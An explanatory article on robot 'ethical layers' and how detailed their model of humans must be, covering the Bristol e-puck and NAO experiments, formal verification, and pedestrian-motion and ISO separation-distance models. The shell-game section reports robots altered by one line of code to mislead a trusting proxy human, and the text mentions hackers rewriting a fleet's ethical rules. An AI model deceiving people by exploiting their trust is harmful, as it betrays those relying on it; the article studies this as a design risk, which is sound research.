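# How detailed a model of the human a robot's ethical layer needs

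## What an ethical layer is and why it needs a model of the human

An ethical layer is a supervising part of a robot's controller. Before the robot acts, the layer predicts the outcome of each possible action, checks it against a set of ethical rules, and then blocks some actions or enforces others. Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield, roboticists at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, set out the design in a 2016 preprint, *An architecture for ethical robots*, and a revised 2017 journal version, *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*.

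The people near a robot are the main reason for having an ethical layer and the main difficulty in building one. An action's effect on a person depends partly on what she does next, so the layer has to contain a human model. This model is whatever the robot assumes or has learned about how people move, decide, believe or feel, and uses to predict them. Vanderelst and Winfield thought it might be the hardest component to build, but that it could stay modest because it would only have to match the robot using it.

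### The layer and its cycle

Robot controllers are built in very different ways, but most fit a scheme of three levels that differ in how abstract they are and how fast they work. The top level sets a long-term goal, which in Vanderelst and Winfield's example is to deliver a package to room 221. The middle level turns the goal into tasks like following the corridor and opening the door. The bottom level turns each task into movements, such as raising an arm and turning the wrist joint.

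The ethical layer is a fourth level that checks what the other three propose. Ronald Arkin and colleagues had already designed a separate checker of this kind, the "ethical governor", for autonomous weapons. According to Dennis and Fisher (2018) in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, the governor intercepted all commands involving lethal force and vetoed any that violated a prohibition or left an obligation unmet. Ethical reasoning could in principle run throughout the controller, as Vanderelst and Winfield think it most likely does in humans. They kept it in a separate layer so that engineers could inspect and formally verify it without analysing the whole robot, and swap it for another version when the robot moves to a different job.

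Later designs have kept this arrangement. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues put the ethical reasoning in a separate layer over an ordinary layered controller. In *Mechanical Conscience*, Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026) describe a supervisory filter that reduces violations of a set of norms while changing the intended action as little as possible. They name ethical governors and the Bristol simulations as its closest predecessors.

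Suppose the delivery robot has reached the door of room 221 and someone is standing behind the door. The controller generates two options, opening the door now or waiting. The simulation module runs each option forward from the current state of the world, the robot and the person, using three models. A model of the robot's controller converts the task of opening the door into arm movements, so the layer can evaluate even a distant goal by the actions it leads to. A model of the world covers the door, the walls and the bodies. The human model predicts whether the person will stay put, step back or reach for the handle while the door swings.

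For each proposal, the simulation module passes the predicted states of the robot and the person to the evaluation module, which reduces them to one number or to a verdict of admissible or inadmissible. Opening the door gets a low score because the door hits someone in the simulation, so the layer inhibits it. The preprint adds a feedback loop that searches for alternatives when no proposal is good enough. Here the predicted collision triggers the search, and the robot may warn the person before it opens the door. The cycle then starts again from the new situation.

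*Robots with Internal Models* (Winfield, 2014) described a forerunner of the ethical layer that only ruled out unsafe actions and left the robot's controller to choose among the rest. The ethical layer can also enforce an action, sending the robot somewhere its controller did not intend to go, based on a prediction.

### Why the layer has to predict people

Winfield's chapter gives a simple example of why the prediction has to include people. A robot and a person are near a deep hole, and the person is heading for it. The robot simulates each of its four possible next actions and rates the danger to itself and the person from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

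| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead to the left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead to the right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the person before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

Without the figures for the person, turning left and standing still both look faultless, even though she falls into the hole either way. When those figures are included, the best action is for the robot to move into her path, causing a low-speed collision. This breaks the ordinary rule against bumping into people, but *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) defends it as the more ethical option because it avoids the greater harm. Every figure in the third column depends on a prediction that the person will keep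 walking as she is now, which can't be made from knowledge of the robot and the hole alone.

Under Winfield's rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes any action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action least dangerous to the person. The robot needs the human model in both cases, because it must first determine whether its choice affects the person's safety.

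A layer that does not judge by consequences can do without a human model. In *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026) trained a language model to classify short descriptions of conduct as acceptable or unacceptable, then applied it to written descriptions of a robot arm's tasks. Their governor computes a risk score from the classifier's output and moves the arm to a safe pose if the score exceeds a threshold, without simulating anyone. On held-out descriptions, the classifier was right about 73% of the time and missed roughly a third of the unacceptable cases. A better classifier would make fewer errors, but it would still give a task description the same score whether the person beside the arm was leaning in or walking away.

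How much prediction a layer needs also depends on what its rules forbid. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which Vanderelst and Winfield used as a test case, says that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, worked out a version of the first part, the ban on injury, for software agents and only sketched the second. They gave the agent conditions it must never violate, such as a ban on deleting a file without a backup, and had its planner check the effects of each new action against them. The check is quick, and it needs no human model because they assumed that the agent was the only cause of change in its world.

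For the second half, they considered applying the same conditions to the people around the agent, so that it would try to stop others from violating them. But the agent had no representation of what those people were trying to achieve, and it might tidy up while they were still working. Weld and Etzioni also expected users to find an agent that watched them this way extremely annoying. An agent with incomplete information might also refuse useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers it might be able to prevent.

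To avoid causing harm, a robot has to predict what people within reach of its movements will do while it is moving. To avoid allowing harm, it has to predict what will happen to a person if it does nothing, possibly in places it would otherwise never go near, and how she will respond to each way of stepping in. Dennis and Fisher point out that simulating other agents allows a robot to detect this kind of indirect harm, such as failing to intercept someone who is walking into danger. The prediction can also determine which options the robot has. In an example from *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), the planner predicts that a person is moving towards a dangerous place and then generates points where the robot could cut across her path. Without a human model, a planner of this kind would never include the rescue among the options to be evaluated.

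### The human model and the ethical rules

The human model is part of the simulation module, which predicts what will happen, while the ethical rules are part of the evaluation module, which rates how good or bad that would be. Either can be wrong while the other is right. Winfield described this division in a 2014 Robohub blog post about an early version of the machinery, *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures*. He wrote that what counts as a bad consequence depends on the purpose, and that the same simulation can serve a safer robot, an ethical one, or one that has to comply with an industrial standard.

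*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) showed that once a robot can predict the outcomes of its actions, only a small change separates good conduct from bad. In the experiment, one robot assisted a second robot, which stood in for a human, in a game with a right and a wrong button. For every possible action, the assistant calculated one score for itself and one for the human. When it maximised the human's score, it pointed out the right button whenever the human headed for the wrong one. When it maximised its own score, it went for the right button itself and ignored the human. When it maximised the negative of the human's score, it steered the human away from the right button. All three versions used the same human model and differed in a single line of code.

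Winfield's hole example can also show the opposite fault. Suppose the person has seen the hole and intends to stop at its edge. The rule of choosing the least dangerous outcome for her is still sound, but the human model wrongly predicts that she will fall, so the robot knocks into someone who was in no danger. Changing how the robot ranks outcomes would not correct the prediction.

### Three senses of complexity

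A model of a human can be complex in three senses, and confusing them leads to mistakes in arguments about how much of a model a robot needs.

Breadth of domain is the range of places, tasks and people the model has to cover. A domain-limited model has to be right only within one such range, such as the staff of one kind of factory hall. The preprint gives an even narrower case, a robot that reminds a patient to take her medicine and has to decide whether to accept a refusal. Much of the prediction can come from outside the robot, because a health worker or a database can supply estimates of the medicine's expected benefit and the harm of going without it.

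Fidelity is how finely and accurately the model reproduces the behaviour it covers. A low-fidelity simulation moves people along simple projected paths. Physics simulators at the high end reproduce bodies and sensors in detail, although Vanderelst and Winfield add that a truly high-fidelity simulation might also need a sophisticated model of human behaviour. If fidelity is too low, the predictions don't resemble what really happens, but raising it takes more computing time. Winfield mentions a humanoid robot whose internal simulation ran at about a quarter of real time on a workstation, which is too slow for a layer that must finish before the hazard arrives.

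A model's depth is how far it goes beyond visible motion to include goals, beliefs and feelings. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute such states to others and use them to predict what those others will do. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, treats it as the ability to form a predictive model of oneself and others. The preprint argues for some depth using the example of a person running down a corridor with a package. A robot that only extrapolates her motion predicts that she will keep running. If opening the door to room 221 is dangerous, a robot that can infer she is heading there can act before she touches the handle. The journal version goes further and proposes that the layer simulate people's emotions and use them to judge how desirable an action is.

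How detailed a model of the human a robot needs depends partly on its ethical rules. A rule about collisions may require little more than positions and speeds. Dennis and Fisher observe that Bristol-style simulation is not effective for establishing risks to a person's free will and autonomy. They imagine a home-support robot whose owner smokes. The robot might have to confirm that she knows the dangers and, if she does, let her smoke.

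A model can score high in one of these senses and low in another. A model of a patient's comfort while a robot lifts her out of bed has some depth but almost no breadth. A model that assumes people walk in straight lines is shallow and crude, but it roughly fits nearly anyone on foot.

### The matching claim

Vanderelst and Winfield's claim that a robot's model of the human can be modest began as a claim about ethical rules. In the preprint, under the heading "Specialized ethics", they argued that engineers can build an ethical robot without a complete theory of ethics. Any given robot has a finite range of movements and sensor readings and works in a restricted domain, so a limited set of rules should be able to govern it. They remarked that it should be easier to formulate what makes a good driver than what makes a good person, and gave driverless cars, personal assistants and military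 robots as examples of robots for which such rules should be feasible.

The preprint's claims about the human model were more cautious. It described a general and reliable model as "a daunting challenge", though one "somewhat lessened if situation-specific models can suffice". Its examples were a robot that infers the goals of factory workers and a driverless car that infers the goals of other road users.

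Vanderelst and Winfield's revised article appeared online in *Cognitive Systems Research* in May 2017 and in a volume dated May 2018. In it they applied the argument from limited domains to the human model itself. They called the model potentially the most challenging component of the layer, then wrote that its complexity "only needs to match the robot's complexity and domain of application". They reused the sentence that had declared ethical rules feasible almost word for word, replacing rules with human models and keeping the same three robots as examples. They now described the choice of ethical rules as largely an outstanding problem.

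The claim covers robots that engineers can currently build and that have limited domains. The human model has to match both the robot's domain and its complexity. The domain corresponds to the model's breadth. The article does not define "the robot's complexity", but the sentence before the claim mentions current robots' limited degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways they can move. If complexity means degrees of freedom, a robot that can do little needs to predict little about how people will respond. The claim does not mention fidelity or depth, so it leaves open how much of either a match would require.

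In support, Vanderelst and Winfield cite human models that worked in narrow settings. One lets a robotic shopping assistant predict when to approach a customer, and another robot learned to recognise when approaching people is acceptable in different social settings. RIBA, a nursing-care robot, estimates a person's comfort while lifting them from a bed. They also cite research on robots that move through shared spaces without breaking social rules. Each model is limited to one kind of question about people, and none was built for an ethical layer. Vanderelst and Winfield tested their own layer with a human model of four assumptions and a second robot in place of the person.

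## The Bristol robots: an ethical layer with a four-assumption human model

The Bristol group's first ethical robot had an even simpler human model than the one with four assumptions. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) described a small wheeled robot that predicted a person's movements by assuming she would keep moving in a straight line at her current speed.

### The wheeled robots

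They recreated the example of the person and the hole in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres, using e-pucks, small robots designed for teaching. The hole was virtual, a 60 cm square that only the ethical robot could sense. A second e-puck, the proxy human, played the part of the person. It had no ethical layer and drove straight ahead, turning only to avoid obstacles that its infrared sensors detected at close range. A tracking system gave the ethical robot the proxy's position and heading.

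Winfield and colleagues made the predictions with a robot simulator, a program in which developers test code before running it on a real machine. In a talk, Winfield (2025) recalled realising that this technology was already mature and common in robotics research. The simulator ran on a laptop, because it needed more computing power than the e-puck had, and it ran about 600 times faster than real time. The robot made a new decision every half second, which left time for about 300 seconds of simulated movement per decision. They simulated each action for ten seconds, long enough for the proxy to travel 70 cm, so the robot could compare about 30 possible actions each time. Each action was a drive to one point on a six-by-five grid covering the area around the hole and the robot's goal.

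A hand-written table of danger scores works for four actions but not for thirty, so the Bristol researchers replaced it with formulas. One scored each grid point by how near it would bring the robot to its goal. A second, stronger formula favoured points close to the proxy, but applied only when the simulation showed the proxy in danger. According to *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, the robot took the action with the highest weighted sum, and the weights still put the person's safety first, so that no gain elsewhere could make up for harm to the proxy.

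Alone in the arena, the robot steered round the hole every time. When one proxy was heading for the hole, the robot left its route and drove into the proxy's path. This set off the proxy's avoidance reflex, which turned the proxy away from the hole. The robot saved the proxy in every run and then went on to its goal.

The proxy did not drive perfectly straight, so the straight-line assumption was slightly wrong even for a robot. This did no harm because the simulation restarted from the tracked positions every half second, and the error shrank as the two robots approached each other. Frequent correction can therefore make up for a crude model if the person does not move far between corrections. The proxy moved about 3.5 cm in half a second. Someone walking at an ordinary 1.4 metres a second covers 70 cm in that time, which is as far as the proxy travelled in the whole ten seconds of simulation.

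### Two people in danger at once

In a further trial, two proxies headed for the hole from equal distances. Over 33 runs, the robot saved one proxy in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14, according to Winfield's Robohub article *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014).

The videos showed why the robot sometimes saved neither proxy when it clearly had time to save one. It started towards one, then almost immediately turned towards the other, and while it was "dithering" both reached the hole. When it succeeded, it did so largely by chance. The robots never started from exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, so sometimes the simulation detected danger to one proxy first, and the robot was already on its way before the simulation detected danger to the other.

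Winfield later repeated the dilemma with humanoid robots and reports that, in three of five trials, the robot set off towards one proxy and then switched to the other.

These failures came from how the robot chose, not from its human model. The model correctly predicted that both proxies would reach the hole, and a more detailed one would have predicted the same. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) explain in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots* that the robot is in effect memoryless because it decides from scratch each time. They considered making it stick to its first decision but judged that just as bad. They had also deliberately left out any rule for choosing between the two proxies because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis, not an engineering one.

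### The humanoid robots and the four assumptions

When the group moved from e-pucks to NAO robots, humanoids about 60 cm tall, Winfield noted that e-pucks are not ideal for studying how robots and people interact. In *Towards ethical robots* (2015), he credits Vanderelst with rebuilding the whole prediction system from scratch for the NAOs. Vanderelst and Winfield's journal article describes the resulting layer.

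The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and contained two small tables, A and B, one of which the researchers designated as dangerous. A blue NAO robot had the ethical layer, which ran about once a second. A red NAO played the person and could give the blue one a spoken order, either "Go to location A" or "Go to location B". The red robot walked at about 3 cm a second and the blue one at up to 8 cm a second, which made it easier for the blue robot to intercept the red one.

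In each cycle, the blue robot's controller first estimated where the red robot was going. It compared the direction of the red robot's gaze with the directions to A and B, and took the table at the smaller angle as the red robot's goal. It then listed places where the blue robot could go: A, B and three evenly spaced points along the red robot's predicted path. It dropped any that the blue robot could not reach before the red robot. If the red robot was standing still, the list contained only A and B.

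For each place on the list, the simulation module predicted where both robots would end up, using four assumptions about the human:

1. She walks in a straight line to her goal.
2. She is less safe the closer she is to the dangerous location.
3. She stops when she is within 0.5 m of the robot.
4. She prefers her orders to be obeyed.

Only the first and third assumptions predict what the person will do. The second and fourth concern what is good for her. The journal version added the fourth, which treats obedience as something she wants. In the preprint, obedience was part of the ethical rules. Once the person had given an order, the layer ignored the robot's own safety, so if she was in no danger, all the options scored about the same and the robot followed the order. The added assumption gives the model a little depth, since a preference is not a visible movement, but the preference has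 the same strength for every person and every order.

The list also leaves out two assumptions the controller needs before the simulation can start: that people look where they are going, and that the person is going to A or B.

### One decision in numbers

The simulation module turned the person's predicted distance from the danger into a safety score between 0 and 1:

safety = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(d − t)))

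Here d is the distance in metres at the end of the simulated movement, b is 10 and t is 0.25 m. The score rises steeply, from 0.08 at the danger itself to 0.5 at 25 cm, 0.92 at half a metre and almost 1 at a metre. Vanderelst and Winfield say they chose b and t arbitrarily and that other values gave similar results. They used the same formula for the robot's own safety. A third score, for obedience, was 1 if the action carried out an order, −1 if it disregarded one and 0 if there was no order.

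The evaluation module combined the three scores into one measure of desirability:

- If the person's safety is above 0.75, desirability = the robot's safety + 0.75 × obedience.
- If the person's safety is 0.75 or less, desirability = the person's safety.

The 0.75 in the first line is read here as a weight on obedience because that fits what the robots did. If the rule had subtracted 0.75 instead, the robot would have obeyed its order in the fourth experiment while the proxy walked into danger. The threshold, also 0.75, corresponds to about 36 cm from the danger. If the layer predicts that the person will end up farther away than that, it treats her as safe and considers only the robot's orders and safety.

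Suppose A is dangerous, the person is walking towards it, and she has ordered the robot to go to B, which is well clear of A. The distances below are invented for illustration, and the scores follow from the formulas.

| Robot's option | Person's predicted distance from A | Person's safety | Robot's safety | Obedience | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B, as ordered | 0 m | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.08 |
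| Intercept her, ending 0.8 m from A | 1.3 m | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Go to A itself | 0.5 m | 0.92 | 0.08 | −1 | −0.67 |

Going to A would also save her, because she would stop half a metre short of the robot, but it would expose the robot to danger for no further benefit. Intercepting her on the way is the best option.

To keep the robot from switching back and forth over small differences, the layer enforced the best option only if its score was ahead by at least 0.2. In the journal article, this lead is over the next best option. Applied literally, that rule would block the rescue in the example, because interception beats obedience by only 0.17 and other interception points would score almost the same as the best one. In the preprint, the lead is over the worst option, which is 0.92 here, so the rescue goes ahead.

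The decision depends almost entirely on the first number in the table. If the model predicted that the person would stop on her own half a metre short of A, her safety would be 0.92, obeying her would score 1.75, and the robot would walk to B.

The published figures suggest that something like this was true of the proxy. Both NAOs had a low-level routine that stopped them half a metre from their goal, but the simulation extended an unobstructed path all the way to the table. A more accurate simulation would have given the red robot a safety score of 0.92, and the blue robot would have continued to follow its orders. The rescue therefore depended on a prediction error, though one on the side of caution.

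### Four experiments

Vanderelst and Winfield ran four experiments of five trials each, changing only the robots' goals, the orders and which table was dangerous. Each experiment tested one part of Asimov's laws, which rank human safety above obedience and obedience above the robot's own survival.

| Experiment | Person | Robot's initial goal | Dangerous table | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
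| 1. Self-preservation | Stands still, gives no order | B | B | Went to A instead |
| 2. Obedience | Stands still, orders the robot to B | B | B | Went to B despite the danger |
| 3. Human safety | Walks to A, gives no order | B | A | Intercepted the person, then went to B |
| 4. Safety over obedience | Walks to A, orders the robot to B | B | A | Intercepted the person first, then obeyed |

The preprint adds a control for the fourth experiment. In this control, A was safe and B was dangerous. The robot let the person walk on and went to B as ordered, so it disobeyed only when her safety required it.

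The first two experiments hardly use the human model, because the red robot stands still and the layer has no path to predict. In the third and fourth, the blue robot succeeds only if its model is right about the red robot's goal, path and reaction to being approached. Vanderelst and Winfield treat the danger as over once the red robot has stopped, and the blue robot then leaves. But a person who still wanted to reach A could start walking again.

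### A robot in place of the person

In all these trials, the experimenters had programmed the proxy to behave much as the human model assumed. The red NAO went to one of the two tables and turned its head towards its goal, so gaze was a reliable clue. It had the same half-metre stopping rule that the model attributed to people. It had no information about the danger, never switched goals and never tried to walk round the blue robot.

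The experiments therefore do not test the human model against people, and the success rate does not measure how often a person would look at one table while walking to another, or sidestep a small robot that got in her way. They do show that a layer with a roughly correct model can generate options, predict their outcomes, rank them and take over from the controller in time, on real robots with noisy position data and imperfect walking. This was worth showing because most earlier work in the field had been theoretical or limited to simulation. Vanderelst and Winfield call their result a proof of concept.

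It also limits how much the experiments can support the claim that a human model only has to match the robot and its domain. The four assumptions matched this domain because the same people built both. In a hospital or on a road, the designers would have to find out how people behave and fit the model to that.

Some of the group's other experiments come closer to a real test. Winfield describes a corridor in which one e-puck had to get past five others that moved with simple obstacle avoidance. The e-puck predicted that each would keep its speed and direction unless something was in the way. It travelled slightly farther than a robot that only reacted to obstacles, but the chance of another robot coming within its safety radius fell to zero. Here too, the model described the other robots fairly accurately.

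In a follow-up, two robots with the same prediction system approached each other head-on, each assuming that the other would go straight on. In four of five runs they passed without trouble. In the fifth, both turned into each other's path at the same moment and sidestepped back and forth, like two pedestrians, before they got clear. The straight-line model had worked with proxies that ignored the robot, but it became unreliable when the proxy was also predicting the robot's movements and planning to get out of its way, as people do.

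By default, the NAO assumed that the proxy was unaware of the danger. In some experiments it could check this assumption by calling out "danger!". If the proxy answered "ok, understood", the NAO reclassified it from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and let it walk on. This is a very small step towards modelling what a person knows, and it uses the person's reply instead of a prediction. It works only if the reply is honest and the person has understood which danger the robot meant.

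The group also tried using a robot's model of itself as its model of others. One NAO watched another walk to a goal and then imitated it. When the other robot made a detour although the direct path was free, the watcher inferred that the detour was part of the aim and copied it. When an obstacle had forced the detour, the watcher went straight to the goal. To tell the two cases apart, it simulated the actions that each possible goal would require. This works well between two robots of the same design. Winfield cautions that a robot that can predict its own behaviour can't necessarily predict anyone else's, and that people are quite unlike the robots. The richer models of people that researchers have built start from human behaviour instead.

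### The shell game

In the experiment with the right and wrong buttons, a robot assistant helped, competed with or misled a proxy human. The experiment used the same NAOs and much of the same code. Vanderelst and Winfield based it on the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Only the assistant had information on which button was right. Once a second, it compared five actions: doing nothing, walking to the left or right button, and pointing to the left or right button. It inferred the proxy's goal from the proxy's direction of movement, not from its gaze.

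The human model added one important assumption: whenever the robot pointed to a button, the person would believe it, drop her own plan and go there. This assumption held because the proxy was programmed to respond that way.

Each agent's score came from the same safety formula, with the wrong button in place of the dangerous table. The traces, from three repetitions of each situation, show that robots could use the model's new assumption either to help the proxy or to mislead it. The proxy changed course when the aggressive robot pointed to the wrong button, just as it did when the helpful robot pointed. If the proxy was already heading for the wrong button, the aggressive robot did nothing. The competitive robot did not point. It walked to the right button and, when the proxy was going there too, blocked the way.

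This suggests that, besides taking more computing time, a more detailed human model can make a hostile robot more harmful. A robot that models only a person's movement can get in her way, but if it also models her trust, it can deceive her too. Vanderelst and Winfield expected ethical robots to need some understanding of people's weaknesses, preferences, desires and emotions, and observed that a better understanding gives more scope to anyone who wants to build an unethical robot.

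The 2016 preprint concluded that ethical robots need regulation and legislation. The version published in 2018 took a darker view of the risk. It discussed dishonest manufacturers, badly chosen user settings and, most seriously, hackers who change the ethical rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars, and it ended by doubting whether safety-critical robots should make ethical decisions at all. The experiment, a laboratory game, shows only that the change is easy for someone who already has access to the code. It did not test how easily an outsider could get that access. Still, the argument gives designers a reason to include in a human model only what the robot's task requires.

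### A proof about the choice

A layer that takes control of a robot should be reliable, so the Bristol group worked with computer scientists at Liverpool to prove properties of it. They used model checking, in which a program checks whether a stated property holds in every possible execution of a system.

The first attempt, in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the wheeled-robot experiment on a five-by-five grid, with two people who each had a 50% chance of stepping towards the hole at every turn. The checker could not prove that nobody ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. It did prove that a person never fell in if the robot had detected that she was in danger and had a safe path to her. But the rebuilt system was a separate program from the one on the robots, and its rescue probabilities differed considerably from those in the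 experiment.

Bremner and colleagues therefore redesigned the layer in 2019 so the checker could work from the robot's own decision code. They replaced the single desirability number with explicit rules that compare two options at a time, first by the danger to the person, then by the distance from the ordered destination, then by the danger to the robot. If both options meet a fixed threshold on one of these criteria, the rules treat them as equal and move on to the next. Otherwise, they choose the better one. The layer adds three interception points of its own only if all the controller's proposals leave the person too close to danger.

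The human model still had four assumptions, but they were different ones:

1. The person walks in a straight line to her goal.
2. Her goal is always an object in the environment.
3. She does not know which objects are dangerous.
4. She plans a path round known obstacles and stops within 0.5 m of the robot.

The preference for obedience is again part of the ethical rules, and the layer no longer needs the person's gaze to infer her goal. Instead, it extends her line of travel and takes the object nearest to that line as her goal. The third assumption was implicit in the earlier layers and is now explicit. It is a claim about the person's beliefs, and the layer applies it to everyone.

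With this layer, Bremner and colleagues repeated the NAO experiments and reported one representative trial of each. The robot again stopped the proxy in time, but errors in the simulated walking times made the robot arrive from the side instead of meeting the proxy on its path. The team used two measures that allow for such errors without making the predictions more accurate. They set the danger threshold at 1.5 m, although a robot counted as in danger only within 1 m. They also added a rule that, while the person is still far from danger, the robot should prefer interception points where it will have longer to wait for her. In the trial with that rule, the robot met the proxy directly on its path.

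The team then used the model checker to try to prove that the decision module had properties corresponding to Asimov's laws. The first was that the layer never selects an option that puts the person in significant danger if another would put her in less. With two options, each proof took less than a minute and covered 1,192 states. With three options, the team gave up after a week. They succeeded only after adding assumptions about the comparisons, such as that if option 1 is safer than 2 and 2 is safer than 3, then 1 is safer than 3. Each proof then took between 64 and 77 hours and covered about 1.7 million states.

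The simulation module never runs in these proofs. The checker feeds the decision module every combination of inputs it could receive, such as "the person is close to danger" or "option 1 leaves her safer than option 2", and confirms that the choice is right for each one. The result does not depend on whether the inputs are true. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that no one can show that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, "but we can show its actions are taken for ...".

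Some of those reasons come from the human model, which the proof does not cover. Suppose a technician is walking towards a dangerous machine to switch it off. She knows exactly what it is, but the third assumption is that she does not. The simulation module therefore predicts that she is about to come to harm, and the decision module correctly picks the option that keeps her farthest from the machine. The robot blocks her way, even though all the verified properties hold throughout.

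Such a mistake would at least leave evidence, because a recorder that Bremner and colleagues call an ethical black box logs the positions of the robot and the person, the options, the predicted scores for each option and the rule used to choose between them. The log would not include what the person knew about the robot, but an investigator could compare where the layer predicted she would go with where she went, and so tell a bad prediction from a bad rule.

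## Kinds of human model, from straight-line motion to beliefs and feelings

The Bristol robots' model of the human consisted of four assumptions. Other roboticists have built models that range from a single line of arithmetic to software that tracks what a person believes. Most of these models are one of six kinds, which can be compared using a single scene.

A woman enters a factory hall and walks across it at 1.4 metres a second. The far wall has two doors six metres apart, each 6.7 metres from her. The right door leads to the canteen, and the left door leads to a room where builders have taken up the floor. A robot with an ethical layer stands against that wall, midway between the doors. She needs 4.8 seconds to reach either door, and the robot needs 3 seconds to get in front of the left one. The ethical layer therefore has 1.8 seconds to decide whether to send the robot there, and she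 takes between three and four steps in that time.

### Motion at constant speed

The simplest model calculates the person's speed and direction from her last two positions and extends her path in a straight line. It produces a single path, needs no training and requires almost no computation.

The straight-line model is also hard to beat. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues compared it with neural networks in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (2019), using recordings of 1,950 pedestrians at five places. Each model predicted the next 4.8 seconds of walking, the time the woman needs to reach a door. The straight line ended 0.83 metres from the person's true position on average, while two of the best networks of the time were off by 0.91 and 0.94 metres. The networks had learned the walking patterns of the places they were trained on, and these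 did not carry over to other places. Outside one hotel, where most people walked at right angles to the usual direction elsewhere, a standard recurrent network's prediction ended six metres off.

Robots still use the constant-velocity model. *SANDO* (2026), a planner for robots moving among unfamiliar obstacles, tracks each obstacle's acceleration to better estimate its current velocity, then ignores the acceleration when predicting. The position error caused by a wrong velocity grows in proportion to time, but the error caused by a wrong acceleration grows with time squared. Misjudging the woman's velocity by 0.2 metres a second puts the prediction about a metre off after 4.8 seconds, while misjudging her acceleration by 0.2 metres a second squared puts it 2.3 metres off. Schöller and colleagues' results show the same effect, with an average final error of 2.11 metres for a model that assumed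 constant acceleration.

If the woman walks straight to the left-hand door, the model predicts the danger from her first step, but it goes wrong if she turns. She may drift left to read a notice and then head for lunch, and the robot will have blocked a door she was not going to use. Or she may start towards the canteen, remember something and cut across to the left, and by then the robot is too late. The worst prediction that Schöller and colleagues show is for a pedestrian who suddenly turned sharply. They say nobody could have predicted the turn from the pedestrian's earlier motion. Their averages come largely from people walking along open paths, and people probably turn more often near doors.

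### Worst-case bounds

A robot can avoid a person without forecasting her path if it assumes only that she has a top speed. From her position and that speed, it calculates the area she could reach in a given time, a circle that grows as the robot looks further ahead. The robot then keeps clear of the circle.

Industrial safety standards turn this idea into a protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before the person reaches it. Bricher and Müller (2025), who compared deep-learning methods for locating people near a robot arm, give the formula:

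S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person can move before the robot stops, S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C is how far a hand or arm can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in measuring the person's and the robot's positions, respectively.

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives typical values for a small robot arm. The arm moves at 0.3 metres a second, reacts in 0.08 seconds and stops in another 0.15 seconds. C is 8 cm and the two measurement errors are 2 cm each. With an assumed human speed of 0.8 metres a second, chosen with the small workspace in mind, S_h is 18 cm and the total is about 37 cm. At the usual walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, the same arm would need about 56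 cm.

That walking speed comes from International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards. The formula first appeared in a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. According to Bricher and Müller, if no sensor measures a person's speed, the formula assumes the person approaches at 1.6 metres a second from more than half a metre away and at 2.0 when closer. The current standard for robot applications, ISO 10218-2 (*Robotics*, 2025), incorporates most of the specification and has a binding annex on separation distance. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues point out in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) that the standard's 2011 edition only named the method.

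A more general standard, ISO 13855, covers how far any safeguard must be from a hazard. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives the 2024 formula for this distance as S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z. K is the approach speed, T is the whole system's response time, D_DS is the reach past the safeguard, and Z is an application-specific supplement. K is still 1.6 metres a second for walking and 2.0 for arms and hands.

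Even in this very cautious model, the figures are a worst case only for the people, movements and places that the standards cover. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the text of ISO 13855, does not consider running, jumping or falling, and it covers people aged 14 and over. The robot standard assumes working adults in places that exclude the public or restrict public access. A bound that is sound in a factory could therefore fail in a school corridor.

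In the hall, the woman could reach the left-hand door in 4.2 seconds at 1.6 metres a second. The robot must set off after 1.2 seconds whichever way she is walking, so it will go to guard the door whenever anyone comes in for lunch. It must also arrive early and be standing still when she gets near. The low-speed collision that saves the person in Winfield's hole example would break the rule, because the robot would be driving into space that person could reach.

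The safe distance is harder to calculate for a robot that walks. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that a humanoid and a person may be moving toward each other, so their speeds add up. The robot's stopping time also depends on its balance and on where it is in its stride. Engineers can then only base the distance on the longest stopping time they have measured.

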